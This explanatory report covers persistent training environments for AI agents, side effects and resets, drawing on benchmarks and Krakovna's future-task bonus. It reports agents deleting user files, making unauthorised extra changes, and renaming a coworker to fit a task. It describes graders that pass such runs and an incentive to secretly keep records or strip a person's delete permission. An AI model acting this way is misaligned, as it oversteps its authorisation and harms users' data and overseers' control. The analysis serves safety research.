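# Persistent Training Environments and the Side Effects of AI Agents

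## Episodes, resets and side effects

A persistent training environment is a simulated workplace where an AI agent practises tasks, and where files, databases, messages and running programs stay as the agent left them when the next task begins. Usually, the training software instead discards the workplace after every task and starts the next one from a clean copy. Interest in persistence comes from a worry about side effects. If an agent deletes something it should have kept and a clean copy soon restores it, the deletion makes none of the agent's later work harder, so training gives it no reason to be careful. The argument for persistence is that the agent will run into the damage if it is left in place.

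"Agent" here means a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send email or click through a website.

### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring the results of its actions. In the textbook picture, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models, an agent's actions change the state of an environment, and the environment returns a reward, a number that scores the new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and a policy update slightly adjusts the model's weights to make actions from high-reward attempts more likely and actions from low-reward attempts less likely.

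Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, describe an environment as the actions open to the model plus whatever determines their effects, such as a file system or the records in a simulated application. A task is an instruction plus a grader, the program or model that scores the result. In one of their examples, the agent works in a code repository with a failing test, and the grader reruns the tests. In another, the agent makes a pivot table in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader compares it with a reference solution.

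Most of what follows uses a smaller, everyday example. A small firm's shared drive is nearly full, and the office manager asks an agent to free 20 gigabytes. The agent finds a 25-gigabyte folder of scans that nobody has opened for months and deletes it. The folder held last year's invoices. The grader measures only free space on the drive, so the agent gets full reward.

An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward for one learning update. It usually covers one task. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a set of exercises in repairing machine-learning code, follows typical rules and ends an episode when the agent declares itself finished, replies without using a tool, makes too many malformed tool calls, or runs out of turns, text or time. In every case, the same scoring program then runs on the agent's container (an isolated software environment with its own files) as the agent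 left it.

Barber and Denain point out that common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, and that if every attempt gets the same score, there is no signal about which approach was better. A single score is therefore of little use on its own. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) trained coding agents on 16 tasks at a time with 8 attempts at each, so every update needed 128 isolated environments. One pass through its 1,600 tasks takes 12,800 attempts. The comparison is only fair if all 8 attempts at a task start from the same state, so each needs a clean copy of the environment. An attempt that began on a drive another attempt had already half emptied would have an easier job, and its higher score would reflect the head start.

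### What a reset erases

A reset restores the environment to a stored starting state. OpenEnv is an open framework for building training environments, governed by a committee that includes Meta-PyTorch, Nvidia, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* warns that the software is still experimental. In this framework, the `reset` call starts an episode and returns the agent's first view of the environment. The `step` call carries out one action and returns what the agent can see now, along with any reward and a marker for whether the episode is over. According to Hugging Face's *Simulation vs Production Mode*, the orchestrator, meaning the program that runs the training, "owns the episode". Agents act through tools and cannot reset the environment themselves, because the trainer keeps the calls that start, advance and end an episode, as Hugging Face's *MCP Tools in OpenEnv Environments*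 explains.

In the shared drive example, `reset` loads the full drive, including the scanned invoices. The agent makes a few `step` calls to list folders and check sizes, then another that deletes the scans. The agent reports that it has finished, the grader checks the free space, and the reward is 1. The trainer then calls `reset` again, which restores the invoices.

The damage still exists when the grader runs, so it could lower the reward if the grader was written to check for it. The reset then undoes the damage before the next task begins, so no later task can fail, and no later score can drop, because an invoice is missing.

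NVIDIA's *Stateful Environment*, a tutorial for its NeMo Gym framework, gives a minimal example. The server sets a stored counter to 3, and the agent must add 2 and report the result. At the end of the episode, a function returns a reward of 1.0 if the counter equals 5 and 0.0 otherwise. If the server also held someone else's records and the agent deleted them while completing the task, the reward would still be 1.0. NVIDIA treats state that leaks between tasks here as a defect for the programmer to remove. It recommends overwriting any existing counter at the start of each episode, because keeping the old value can cause "subtle bugs" when two episodes share a session.

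*SPROUT* (2026), a training method for long programming tasks, isolates each attempt in its own small virtual machine and saves a snapshot (a stored copy of the file system) after every turn. Training can then branch from the middle of an attempt. Each branch writes its changes to a separate layer on top of the saved history, so several continuations can start from the same progress without affecting one another.

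OpenEnv's design does not require a reset to be complete. According to Hugging Face's *Concepts*, each environment's developer writes the `reset` function, so a developer could write one that changes the instruction but not the files. Persistence, the survival of environment state from one task to the next, would then produce a task chain, which is a series of tasks on the same state with no reset in between. Environment state is everything in the environment that an action can change, including files, accounts and messages.

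A chain of that kind is closer to how people use agents. OpenEnv has a second mode, for live services, that drops the web routes for `reset` and `step`, and an agent working on a real firm's drive has no reset either. Tests of agents, like training, mostly start each task afresh. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that coding benchmarks almost always start the agent from a state with no earlier work on the task, although developers often hand agents work that someone else has already begun.

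### Side effects, failure and misuse

A side effect is a change that the task did not require and that the people affected did not want or authorise. The person affected may not be the person who gave the instruction. For example, an office manager might ask an agent to free up space, and the agent might delete invoices that the bookkeeper needs. Leftover damage is a harmful side effect that is still present in the environment state when the task ends. If the agent notices its mistake and restores the invoices from the recycle bin before reporting back, there is a side effect but no leftover damage.

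Whether an agent did the task and whether it did damage are separate questions, and a grader that asks only about the task mixes up the answers. Suppose training runs four attempts at the shared-drive task, with a reward of 1 for freeing at least 20 gigabytes and 0 otherwise:

| Attempt | Space freed | Invoices | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes old installers and duplicate videos | 22 GB | intact | 1 |
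| Deletes the invoice folder | 25 GB | gone | 1 |
| Clears a small cache and stops | 3 GB | intact | 0 |
| Deletes half the invoice folder and stops | 12 GB | half gone | 0 |

The average reward is 0.5. A training method that subtracts this average (the group baseline) from each score gives +0.5 to both the careful clean-up and the deletion of the invoices, so it reinforces them equally. The attempt that left a folder half-deleted gets −0.5, but only because it fell short of 20 gigabytes.

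Real graders can pass runs that have unrequested side effects. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct solutions to benchmark tasks, added one unrequested change to each, and ran the benchmarks' own checking programs on them. One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to colleagues who owe money for a dinner. A run that sent one colleague the request twice still passed, and three published training methods would have given it the same maximum reward as the correct run. Abrich borrows two terms from software specification: the postcondition, that the requested change happened, and the frame condition, that nothing else changed. Every confirmed error in the audit was a breach of the frame condition. Abrich wrote the edits by hand after reading the checkers' code, so the audit proves that the loopholes exist but doesn't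 measure how often agents fall into them.

Misuse is a separate problem. If the bookkeeper tells the agent to delete the invoices so that an auditor won't find them, the deletion is the task, and the remedy concerns which requests an agent should refuse. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this distinction explicitly. It studies "collateral damage", which it defines as changes outside the user's authorisation that an agent makes while carrying out a harmless request, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user asked to cancel one. Across 2,211 runs by 11 models on email, calendar and ticketing tasks, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also made an unauthorised change. Much of that figure comes from deliberately ambiguous requests, where any change before asking a question counts as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks the rate was 4.1%, which is probably the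 better guide to ordinary work. Both rates count unauthorised changes whether or not they were harmful, so some of the side effects counted would not amount to leftover damage.

*SABER* (2026), which tests coding agents in project workspaces, also supports the separation. Only 2.2% of its runs ended in a justified refusal, while 64.6% ended in harm, and it classifies about a third of the harmful runs as accidental. Its tasks are designed to probe for unsafe behaviour, so the percentages are little guide to how often harm occurs in everyday use. They do suggest that teaching a model to refuse bad requests leaves most of this problem unsolved.

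Under an older definition of side effects, which *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces to 2019 work by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent is penalised for making states of the world unreachable. Deleting the only copy of the invoices is a side effect under either definition. Authorisation is the more useful test for office work, where an unwanted email may do harm even though every file is still recoverable.

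Agents outside training do delete things they should have kept. In July 2026, developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had erased their files. Willison (2026) reproduces an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex. According to Sottiaux, the model most often had full access and no sandbox, tried to redefine the variable that holds the path of the user's home directory to get a temporary folder, and deleted the home directory by mistake. OpenAI spoke of a handful of cases and, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, called them extremely rare. An entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), also lists the loss of whole operational databases, but its summary is machine-written and the claim goes back to the developers' own reports.

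OpenAI had warned of the general problem in February, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which said that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. The company had also noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. To address this, it added a simulated user to training who made conflicting edits, and it rewarded the model for not reverting them.

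### The argument for persistence

A reward of this kind covers only the harm its designers anticipated. They had to think of reverted edits, build the simulated user and write the check, and they would have to repeat that work for invoices and again for duplicate payment requests. Persistence is attractive because designers would not need to list harms in advance. Whatever the agent broke would stay broken and make later tasks go worse, so the ordinary graders of those tasks would supply the penalty.

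For that to happen, five things have to be true.

1. The damage survives the end of the task. Dropping the reset may not be enough, since a nightly job that restores missing folders from backup would bring the invoices back before anyone missed them.
2. A later task depends on what the agent damaged. The next forty tasks might all concern the firm's website, or the chain might stop a month before the tax return is due.
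3. The damage lowers that later task's reward. Asked for last year's sales, the agent could add up the bank statements instead and score full marks. A lenient grader might also accept a plausible wrong total.
4. Training credits the loss to the action that caused it, a problem that goes by the name of credit assignment. If it fails, the update discourages whatever the agent did during the sales task, which may have been to report, quite correctly, that the invoices were missing.
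5. The caution the agent learns also protects what the environment does not contain. Customers, the bank and the tax office are not on the shared drive, and no designer can copy or reset them. An agent could learn to leave invoice folders alone and still send a customer the same bill twice.

Each of these five conditions can fail while the other four hold. For example, an environment might preserve every file through a thousand tasks, but an agent would learn nothing about deletion if no task opened the right folder. Moderate doubts about each condition also add up. Someone who gave each one an 80% chance of holding, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about a 33% chance.

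These failures are hard to tell apart by watching the agent. It deletes the same kind of folder whether the backup job restores the invoices, no task needs them, the grader accepts a wrong total, or the update penalizes the wrong action. Caution that doesn't carry over outside the training environment is even harder to spot, because the agent would look careful in every measurement taken during training.

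## Kinds of environment whose state carries over between tasks

Whether damage survives into the next task depends on when the training software cleans up. Developers often call an environment "persistent" or "stateful" because changes last from one action to the next, but several environments with those labels start every task from a clean copy. Among the systems below, only Darwin Mobile Agent both trains an agent and leaves changes from earlier tasks in place. Its designers did this largely because resetting a phone takes too long.

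### What stays, how long it stays, and who shares it

Three facts describe the persistence of any environment: which changes it keeps, how long it keeps them, and who else works in it.

Many environments keep some kinds of state and lose others. For example, if the training software restarts a container between tasks but keeps its disk, files carry over but running programs stop. If the agent deletes the invoice folder, the folder will still be missing in the next task. If the agent stops the nightly backup program, the restart may start it again, in which case later tasks are not harmed.

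An environment's state can last for a single turn, a task, a chain of tasks or a whole training run. If state lasts for only a single turn, no tool call affects the next. In their paper on *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, a test of agents on office software, Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026) criticise general tests of tool use for treating calls this way. If state lasts for a whole training run, nothing is reset between the first policy update and the last. This report counts state as persistent only if it lasts for a chain of tasks or a whole training run, so a single task doesn't qualify, however long it is.

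An agent can learn some care even when state lasts for only one task. If it deletes a spreadsheet in its fourth turn and needs it in its tenth, it does worse on the task and its reward drops. But this only protects things the agent needs before it finishes. Freeing up disk space never requires opening the invoices, so the agent can delete them without this penalty.

Whether an environment is shared determines whose work an agent can damage. One agent might have a drive to itself for a month, or ten agents might use it alongside a simulated bookkeeper. With ten agents, someone is more likely to need an invoice that has gone missing, but it is harder to tell who lost it.

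The agent's memory is separate from the environment's state. If the agent keeps its notes while the drive is reset to a clean copy, it may remember deleting the invoices but find them still there. The drive can also carry over while the agent starts with an empty conversation, so that it finds the invoices missing and doesn't know why. Notes that the agent saves on the drive are both memory and environment state, and a reset can erase them. The model's weights also carry over, because the purpose of training is to change them.

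*Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes EnterpriseWorldShift, a benchmark that tests how well an agent's knowledge holds up over time in an environment that resets before every run. The agent works in a live copy of ServiceNow, software that companies use to log and route internal requests. In this copy, 25 hidden rules written for the benchmark fire when records change. The agent has to work out these rules by acting, then keep its knowledge correct as they change across four versions of the company. Each reset loads the same 252 records, so a record that the agent ruined in one run is intact at the start of the next.

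### Phones that keep their files

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen et al., 2026) trained a model to operate cloud-hosted Android phones from screenshots, using taps, swipes and typed text. Fully resetting a phone takes several minutes. An episode has at most 32 steps with a two-second wait after each, or about a minute of waiting, so a full reset could easily take longer than the task. The training software therefore only returns the phone to its home screen after each episode, which leaves files and clipboard contents in place.

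Beechey and colleagues present carrying state over between tasks as an advantage for training, as well as a way to save resources. Real phones are cluttered, and resetting the device can't undo some actions, such as posting on social media. They argue that an agent exposed to leftover clutter and irreversible changes should learn behaviour that works in real use.

That is an argument for learning to cope with a mess rather than learning not to make one. Suppose an agent deletes a downloaded ticket that a later task needs. The agent could learn to be careful with downloads or to download the ticket again. Either would raise its later reward, but downloading again may well be easier to learn, because the missing ticket and the new download fall within the same task. Downloading again also works no matter who deleted the ticket.

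Leftover state caused a more immediate problem in training. The main experiments used eight simple tasks, including turning on the dark theme, setting an alarm for 9am on weekdays and changing the home time zone to Hong Kong. Once an agent turns on the dark theme, it stays on, so there is nothing left to do the next time that task comes up. After enough episodes, most settings would already match the tasks, and an agent could succeed by checking the screen and declaring itself finished. Beechey and colleagues call this state saturation and prevent it with periodic hard resets through the cloud provider.

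Those resets also limit how long damage can matter. If the trainer hard-resets a phone after every 20 tasks, damage from the first task can affect 19 later tasks and damage from the twentieth can affect none, for an average of 9.5. A longer interval lets damage reduce reward on more tasks, but it also lets earlier successes make more tasks trivial. A much larger supply of tasks avoids this problem, because the agent then rarely meets a task whose result is already in place.

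Because the phones don't return to a known state, a task may also lack what it needs at the start. Beechey and colleagues deal with this by making the agent responsible for preparation and tidying up. A task can have up to three phases:

1. In the setup phase, the agent creates the conditions the task needs, for example by making sure that a certain file exists.
2. In the execution phase, it carries out the instruction itself.
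3. In the teardown phase, it returns the phone to a neutral state, for example by deleting a file it created.

The agent moves on to the next phase only after completing the current one. In a trial with eight tasks on 16 phones, one task had a setup phase, four had a teardown phase and three had neither. The agent succeeded at the main instructions about as often as in a comparison run with ordinary resets, and it got better at setup and teardown during training. This suggests that an agent can learn to clean up after simple tasks without getting worse at them.

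Teardown covers only what its designer thought to include. A reward that penalises a fixed list of harms has the same weakness. If an agent accidentally deletes a photo while turning on the dark theme, it can pass teardown by turning the theme off again, even though the photo is still deleted. Teardown can also cause damage. For example, an agent told to remove the alarm it set might remove every alarm on the phone because that is quicker.

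A language model assigns the reward based on the screenshots and actions from each attempt. On 296 human-labelled attempts, the best versions of this grader agreed with the human labels about 90% of the time. If the same grader decides whether teardown succeeded, it will sometimes pass a phone that is still in the wrong state. The next task then starts from that state, which an ordinary reset would have prevented.

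Darwin Mobile Agent shows that training in a persistent environment is technically feasible. Beechey and colleagues measured task success, speed and the stability of training, and success rose on the eight tasks. They didn't measure whether training led the agent to do less damage, so their results don't test the main claim about persistence.

### Simulated companies

The best-known simulated companies start each task from a prepared state. Persistence would seem to suit them, since real companies accumulate files, messages and mistakes for years.

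*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) evaluates agents on 175 tasks in a fictional software start-up. The company has its own code repository, document store, project tracker and chat service, and language models play the agent's colleagues. The designers can reset all four services to stock data, and every task comes with code that initialises and finalises the environment. According to the project's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, each task is packaged as a separate container image with a setup script that the user must run.

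Within a task, early actions do matter, because a mistake partway through can lower the final score. Persistence is supposed to produce the same effect between tasks. In one example, the agent had to move unfinished issues into the next work cycle, notify the people responsible, run a script that measures test coverage, write a report and revise it after feedback from a simulated manager. It moved the issues and sent the notifications, but it failed to run the script and never completed the report or the revision.

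Xu and colleagues describe a failure in which an agent needed to ask a particular coworker a question but couldn't find that person on the chat service, so it renamed another user to match. If the company's state carried over into the next task, messages meant for either person might go to the wrong place, and someone would have to find out why. TheAgentCompany's resets hide this problem by restoring the user's old name.

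EnterpriseOps-Gym most likely does not carry state over between tasks, although one published description says it does. Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, a blog post that classifies training environments, writes that it maintains its 164 database tables across episodes, so that actions in one task affect the next. But Malay and colleagues describe 1,150 tasks that each have a single correct final state, which hand-written database queries check when the agent has finished. Reviewers judged whether each task was feasible from its given initial state, and the main results average three runs of every task. If changes carried over, the correct final state would depend on earlier tasks, and the second run of a task would start from a state already altered by the first. The "persistent state changes" in the paper's abstract therefore most likely build up within a task and are cleared when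 it ends.

EnterpriseOps-Gym still gives an idea of what would accumulate without resets. Models often created records without looking up the information those records depend on, such as adding a human-resources topic that belonged to no existing category. The benchmark also includes 30 impossible tasks, in which the right response is to stop and leave the system unchanged. The best model did this 53.9% of the time. The models tested were from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But in a company environment whose state carries over between tasks, even a modest rate of stray records would add up over hundreds of tasks.

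Other simulated office systems explicitly give each task a new environment. *Agent-Diff* (2026), an evaluation built on copies of workplace services such as Slack, gives each task its own section of a database. The software records the contents before and after the agent's work so that a grader can compare them.

*Echoverse*, by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, describes a Microsoft Research system that trains agents in working imitations of applications such as email, banking and accommodation booking. Each attempt gets an untouched copy of the database, because training repeats the same task thousands of times and has to start from the same state each time. In a reinforcement-learning run over five of these applications, the agent's score on tasks kept out of training rose from 58.8% to 68.0%.

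Echoverse comes close to the situation that worries advocates of persistence. Its main grader checks whether the requested change is in the database and ignores any others. An agent told to mark an email as read loses no reward from this grader if it also stars the email. Starring an email is harmless, but the grader would also ignore more serious extra changes, and because each task starts from a clean copy, none of them affects a later task. A second part of the reward, in which a model judges individual steps, may catch some of these changes.

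### Several agents in one workspace

When several agents share a workspace, each can run into damage it didn't cause. The simplest case is overwritten work. Suppose two agents open the same price list at 10:00. The first corrects the prices and saves the file at 10:05. The second updates the firm's address and saves its copy, which still has the old prices, at 10:06. This erases the corrections, although each agent did its job properly.

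The first agent's reward now depends on when the grader checks the prices. The agent gets full marks if the check happens at 10:05 and nothing if it happens at 10:10. Version-control software, which programmers use to track changes to code, would normally refuse the second save until someone had combined the two versions. Ordinary files and database records often lack this protection.

Malay and colleagues tested what happens when agents divide up work on shared records. In one arrangement, a planner wrote a plan and a single agent carried it out. In another, the planned work was then split into subtasks, with a separate agent for each. Dividing the work lowered success from 27.4% to 16.2% in customer service, from 30.4% to 18.5% in human resources and from 22.2% to 20.0% in IT support. Their explanation is that later steps depend heavily on the state that earlier steps leave behind, and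 that splitting the task breaks these links. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from damaged records and how much from information that one agent failed to pass to the next.

Xu and colleagues observed a similar problem in TheAgentCompany. Using GPT-4o, a single agent completed 8.6% of tasks and a multi-agent system completed 4.0%. The multi-agent system handed web browsing to a specialist agent, which often ran out of steps. When the main agent delegated the job again, the specialist often failed to resume its earlier work, even though that work may still have been on the website. The two systems also differed in other ways, so sharing tasks between agents may not explain the whole gap.

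Agents can share a service even when each has its own container. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a training environment for Git in which containers connect to a shared server that hosts the code. Each environment resets its repositories to a configured starting version. If two agents were working in the same repository, a reset for one would presumably discard the other's work too. Designers can avoid this by giving each agent its own repository, but then the agents no longer share anything they could damage.

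It can be difficult to tell which agent is responsible for damage, even with a complete log. Suppose one agent tidies a shared drive and moves last year's invoices into a folder called "Old". A second agent, asked to free up space, deletes that folder. The invoices would have survived if either agent had not acted, so if an agent is fully responsible whenever the loss would not have happened without it, both are fully responsible. The log shows which agent ran the delete command, but not whether the mistake was the deletion or the misleading folder name.

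The trainer has to decide how to penalize the agent that moved the files and the agent that deleted them. If both get the same penalty, training discourages tidying as strongly as deleting. If only the second is penalized, the first has no reason to stop putting important files where they look disposable. The trainer could rerun the day from a snapshot without one agent's actions, but the other agent would see a different drive and might act differently. With ten agents, testing every combination of agents present and absent would take 1,024 runs for a single lost folder.

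### A game world that lasts seven hours

*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) ran 14 agents, each using a different language model, in a shared survival game for seven hours. That is more agents in one environment, and for longer, than in any of the office simulations. Each agent controlled a character that had to eat, rest, gather materials and make equipment, and could build a shelter or explore dungeons. Possessions, buildings and health carried over from one activity to the next, and in the dungeons an enemy could stay wounded after knocking a character out. Agents could also write programs that kept controlling their characters between calls to the model.

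The game has no fixed sequence of tasks and doesn't reset between them, so a seven-hour season resembles one long task chain in which the agents choose most of the tasks. An agent that uses wood for tools has less for its house. Nothing carries over from one season to the next, because the organisers create a new world for every run. They used the game only to evaluate the agents and didn't train any of them on the results.

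The agents responded much more reliably to obvious problems than to ones that were easy to miss. Every agent that ran out of food eventually found something to eat, and every builder whose chosen site the game rejected eventually found a valid one, although one builder was rejected 468 times first. Five agents finished all 37 pieces of a shelter. The public guide explained on the same page how to add a door lock using two units of wood and one of stone, but only three of the five added it. The other two moved on once the counter read 37 out of 37.

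This matters for persistence because leftover damage often goes unnoticed. A missing invoice, for example, produces no error message until someone looks for it. The models never trained in the game, so their behaviour can't show whether training would fix this, but it suggests that a delayed consequence will be hard to learn from unless something in the environment makes it visible.

ASIWorld has less to offer on harm to others, because its agents shared a world but hardly dealt with one another. Lin and colleagues report a single completed trade between agents, of cloth for wood, and two pairs that formed parties but never entered a dungeon together. Most of the consequences in the analysis fell on the agent that caused them. An agent that goes hungry because it planned badly has a reason to plan better, but not to be careful with a neighbour's belongings.

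### What survives in each system

The following table compares the systems by what a new task would find.

| System | What carries over from earlier tasks | When it is cleared | Who shares it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Mobile Agent, by Beechey and colleagues | Files, settings and clipboard, apart from what teardown removes | Periodic hard reset | Successive tasks on one phone | Training |
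| ASIWorld, by Lin and colleagues | Possessions, buildings, health and running programs | New world for each seven-hour run | 14 agents | Evaluation |
| TheAgentCompany, by Xu and colleagues | Nothing, if the user runs the setup as intended | Around each task | One agent and simulated colleagues | Evaluation |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, by Malay and colleagues | Apparently nothing | Most likely before each task | Usually one agent | Evaluation |
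| *Agent-Diff* | Nothing | Before each task | One agent | Evaluation |
| Echoverse, by Pandya and colleagues | Nothing | Before each attempt | One agent | Training, with four applications released for evaluation |
| OpenEnv's Git environment, by Hugging Face | Nothing in the configured repositories | At each reset | Containers on one code server | Training |

### What persistence costs

One practical reason to prefer resets is speed. Tasks in a chain have to run in order, because each starts from the state the previous one left. Trainers can still run many chains in parallel, as Beechey and colleagues did with their phones. Going from 8 phones to 16 shortened their training time, but going to 32 brought no further gain because running the model had become the bottleneck.

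Group baselines are harder to keep fair, because after a few episodes no two phones have the same history. Darwin Mobile Agent avoids this problem by replacing the group baseline with a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward from the current situation. Echoverse compares attempts within a group, so it relies on starting them from identical copies of the environment.

A trainer who wants both persistence and groups could save a snapshot before each task and start eight attempts from it. That leaves eight versions of the drive, and the trainer has to decide which the next task will use. If the next task continues from only one, whatever the other seven attempts broke never affects a later task. If it continues from all eight, with eight new attempts from each, the second task requires 64 attempts and the third requires 512.

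Long episodes add to the expense. Suppose each of the 12,800 attempts in one pass of SWE-MiniSandbox's training were a seven-hour season of ASIWorld, with 14 agents to a world. The pass would take 6,400 hours of play, or about 267 days in a single world. Running a hundred worlds at once would cut that to under three days, but would mean paying for all hundred.

Persistent runs are also difficult to repeat. The starting point of the thirtieth task depends on everything the agent did in the previous 29, and language models usually choose their actions with some randomness. If an agent suddenly does worse, the cause might be a bad policy update, a harder task or a file that went missing two days earlier. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own results. An agent that spends its season building a house has less time for dungeons, so the result of a single run may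 depend as much on the path the agent happened to take as on its ability. They call for repeated runs.

The same uncertainty affects the choice of tasks. Pandya and colleagues try each task four times with the starting model and keep it only if one to three attempts succeed, so that scores are likely to differ between attempts. In a persistent environment, a task's difficulty depends on what happened earlier. For example, setting an alarm is trivial if the alarm already exists and impossible if an earlier attempt removed the clock app.

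Contaminated starting states may be the most serious problem. The best model in EnterpriseOps-Gym completed 37.4% of its tasks with every check passed. At that rate, if tasks are independent, the chance that three in a row end in the right state is about 5%. Even an agent that got 90% of tasks right would have a 35% chance of completing ten without a mistake. Most later tasks in a long chain would therefore start from a state that no designer had checked, and some might be impossible.

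Carried-over state can also cause grading errors, because many graders compare the agent's answer with one the designers stored in advance. Echoverse's stored answers come from database queries on the original data. Suppose a task asks how much customers owe the firm, and the stored answer is $14,000. If the agent correctly recorded a $2,000 payment in an earlier task, the right answer is now $12,000, but the grader marks it wrong and the agent loses reward.

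Recalculating the answer from the current database fixes that case but creates a worse one. If the agent had earlier deleted a $5,000 invoice by mistake, the recalculated answer would be $9,000, and the agent would get full marks for reporting it even though the task needed the missing record. To penalise the deletion without penalising the payment, the grading has to be based on what the accounts would contain if the agent had done all its earlier tasks correctly.

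## Whether a later task depends on what was damaged

If the invoices stay deleted, the agent loses reward only when a later task needs them. A persistent environment therefore discourages only damage that interferes with later tasks.

The idea that later tasks could reveal side effects is older than language-model agents. In the DeepMind paper *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase while crossing a room can't put flowers in it later. On this view, designers only have to describe the tasks that might come next.

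### Rewarding what the agent could still do

In this method the agent never carries out a second task. While it works on the current one, the training algorithm simulates possible future tasks that start from the present state, and it adds a bonus for how easily the agent could complete them. The bonus, or auxiliary reward, is

$$\text{bonus}(s) = \beta \times D(s) \times \big[F(1)\,V_1(s) + F(2)\,V_2(s) + \dots\big]$$

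The symbols have the following meanings:

- $s$ is the present state of the environment.
- The numbers 1, 2 and so on stand for the possible future tasks, and $i$ below stands for any one of them. Each task asks the agent to bring the environment into one particular goal state and pays a reward of 1 for doing so.
- $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next. Krakovna and colleagues treat every possible state as an equally likely goal, so $F(i)$ is 1 divided by the number of states.
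- $V_i(s)$ is the value of task $i$ to an agent that pursues it in the best possible way from $s$. It equals the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps to the goal and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A goal already reached is worth 1, a distant goal is worth less, and an unreachable goal is worth 0.
- $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ if it hasn't. The method treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at any given step.
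- $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest value at which the agent still completes the current task.

Suppose ten tasks might follow the clean-up of the shared drive, all equally likely, and one of them needs the invoices. Let $\gamma$ be 0.99 and $\beta$ be 1, and let every task take ten steps on an undamaged drive. An agent that leaves the invoices intact gets a bonus of 0.904. If the invoices are in the recycle bin, the invoice task takes five extra steps and the bonus is 0.900. If they are permanently deleted, the bonus is 0.814, a reduction about twenty times as large as when they can be recovered.

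### Why reversibility is not enough

A simpler bonus rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state. This is the same formula with only one future task, putting everything back as it was. It works when the agent can do its job without changing anything permanently, for example by walking around the vase.

A bonus for being able to restore the starting state fails when the task itself is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette. Once the agent has broken an egg, it can't restore the kitchen to its starting state and loses the whole bonus. The bonus then gives it no reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire.

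If an agent has to leave a drive with more free space than before, it must delete something permanently. Once it has erased one old installer, the drive can't return to its original state. A penalty that checks only whether the drive can return to that state doesn't increase if the agent erases the invoices too. The future-task bonus still falls with each additional loss, because each one puts more goals out of reach. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described this as a matter of degree. A box pushed against a wall can still slide along it, but a box pushed into a corner can't move at all.

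Treating every state as an equally likely goal causes a different problem, because it ignores which files matter more. Suppose a drive holds 1,000 files, and a state is a list of which files exist. Permanently deleting any one file, whether an invoice or an installer, makes half of all possible states unreachable. Deleting an invoice reduces the bonus more than deleting an installer only if $F$ gives more weight to tasks that need invoices, and someone has to choose those weights. Krakovna told AXRP that a useful measure of side effects probably has to use information about what people value.

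### The incentive to interfere

People and other programs also use things up. When someone eats a sandwich, every future task involving that sandwich becomes impossible, so an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible has a reason to take the sandwich away. The reward creates an interference incentive, which is a reason to prevent changes that the agent did not cause and was not asked to prevent.

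Krakovna and colleagues define an interference incentive by comparison with a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. They remove the reward for the current task and leave only the bonus. If any other policy then earns more than the baseline, the bonus creates this incentive, because the agent has a reason unrelated to its task to depart from the default.

Their simplest example has two states, which could stand for an uneaten sandwich and an eaten one. By default the sandwich gets eaten at the next step, and nobody can uneat it. The agent could instead keep it uneaten. That leaves both goals within reach, since the person could still eat the sandwich one step later. Keeping it earns more whenever

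$$F(\text{uneaten}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{eaten})$$

When $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent gains by interfering unless the task that requires the sandwich to be eaten is at least 100 times as likely as the task that requires it to be uneaten.

A persistent office can create the same incentive without such a bonus. Suppose the bookkeeper deletes old records once the law no longer requires the firm to keep them, and a later task needs those records. The agent scores better if it has secretly kept a copy or taken away the bookkeeper's permission to delete files. The loss lowers the later reward no matter who caused it, so the agent has an incentive to prevent other people's changes as well as its own mistakes.

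Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive by limiting the bonus to what would have been possible by default. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the baseline policy from the start for as many steps as the agent has taken. The result is a reference state.
2. Choose a future task and simulate two agents pursuing it in the best possible way, one from the real agent's state and one from the reference state.
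3. Pay the reward for that task only when both have reached the goal.

In a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result, the value of the task is now $\gamma^{\max(N,N')}$. Here $N$ is the number of steps needed to complete the task from the agent's state and $N'$ is the number needed from the reference state, so the larger number determines the value.

If the person would have eaten the sandwich by default, no simulated agent can reach a goal that requires an uneaten sandwich from the reference state. That goal has a value of 0 whatever the real agent does, so the agent gains nothing by taking the sandwich. Breaking the vase still reduces the agent's reward, because the vase would have been intact by default.

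This works in every deterministic environment because the larger of $N$ and $N'$ is always at least $N'$. No policy can therefore earn more than $\gamma^{N'}$ on any future task, and the baseline policy earns exactly that amount.

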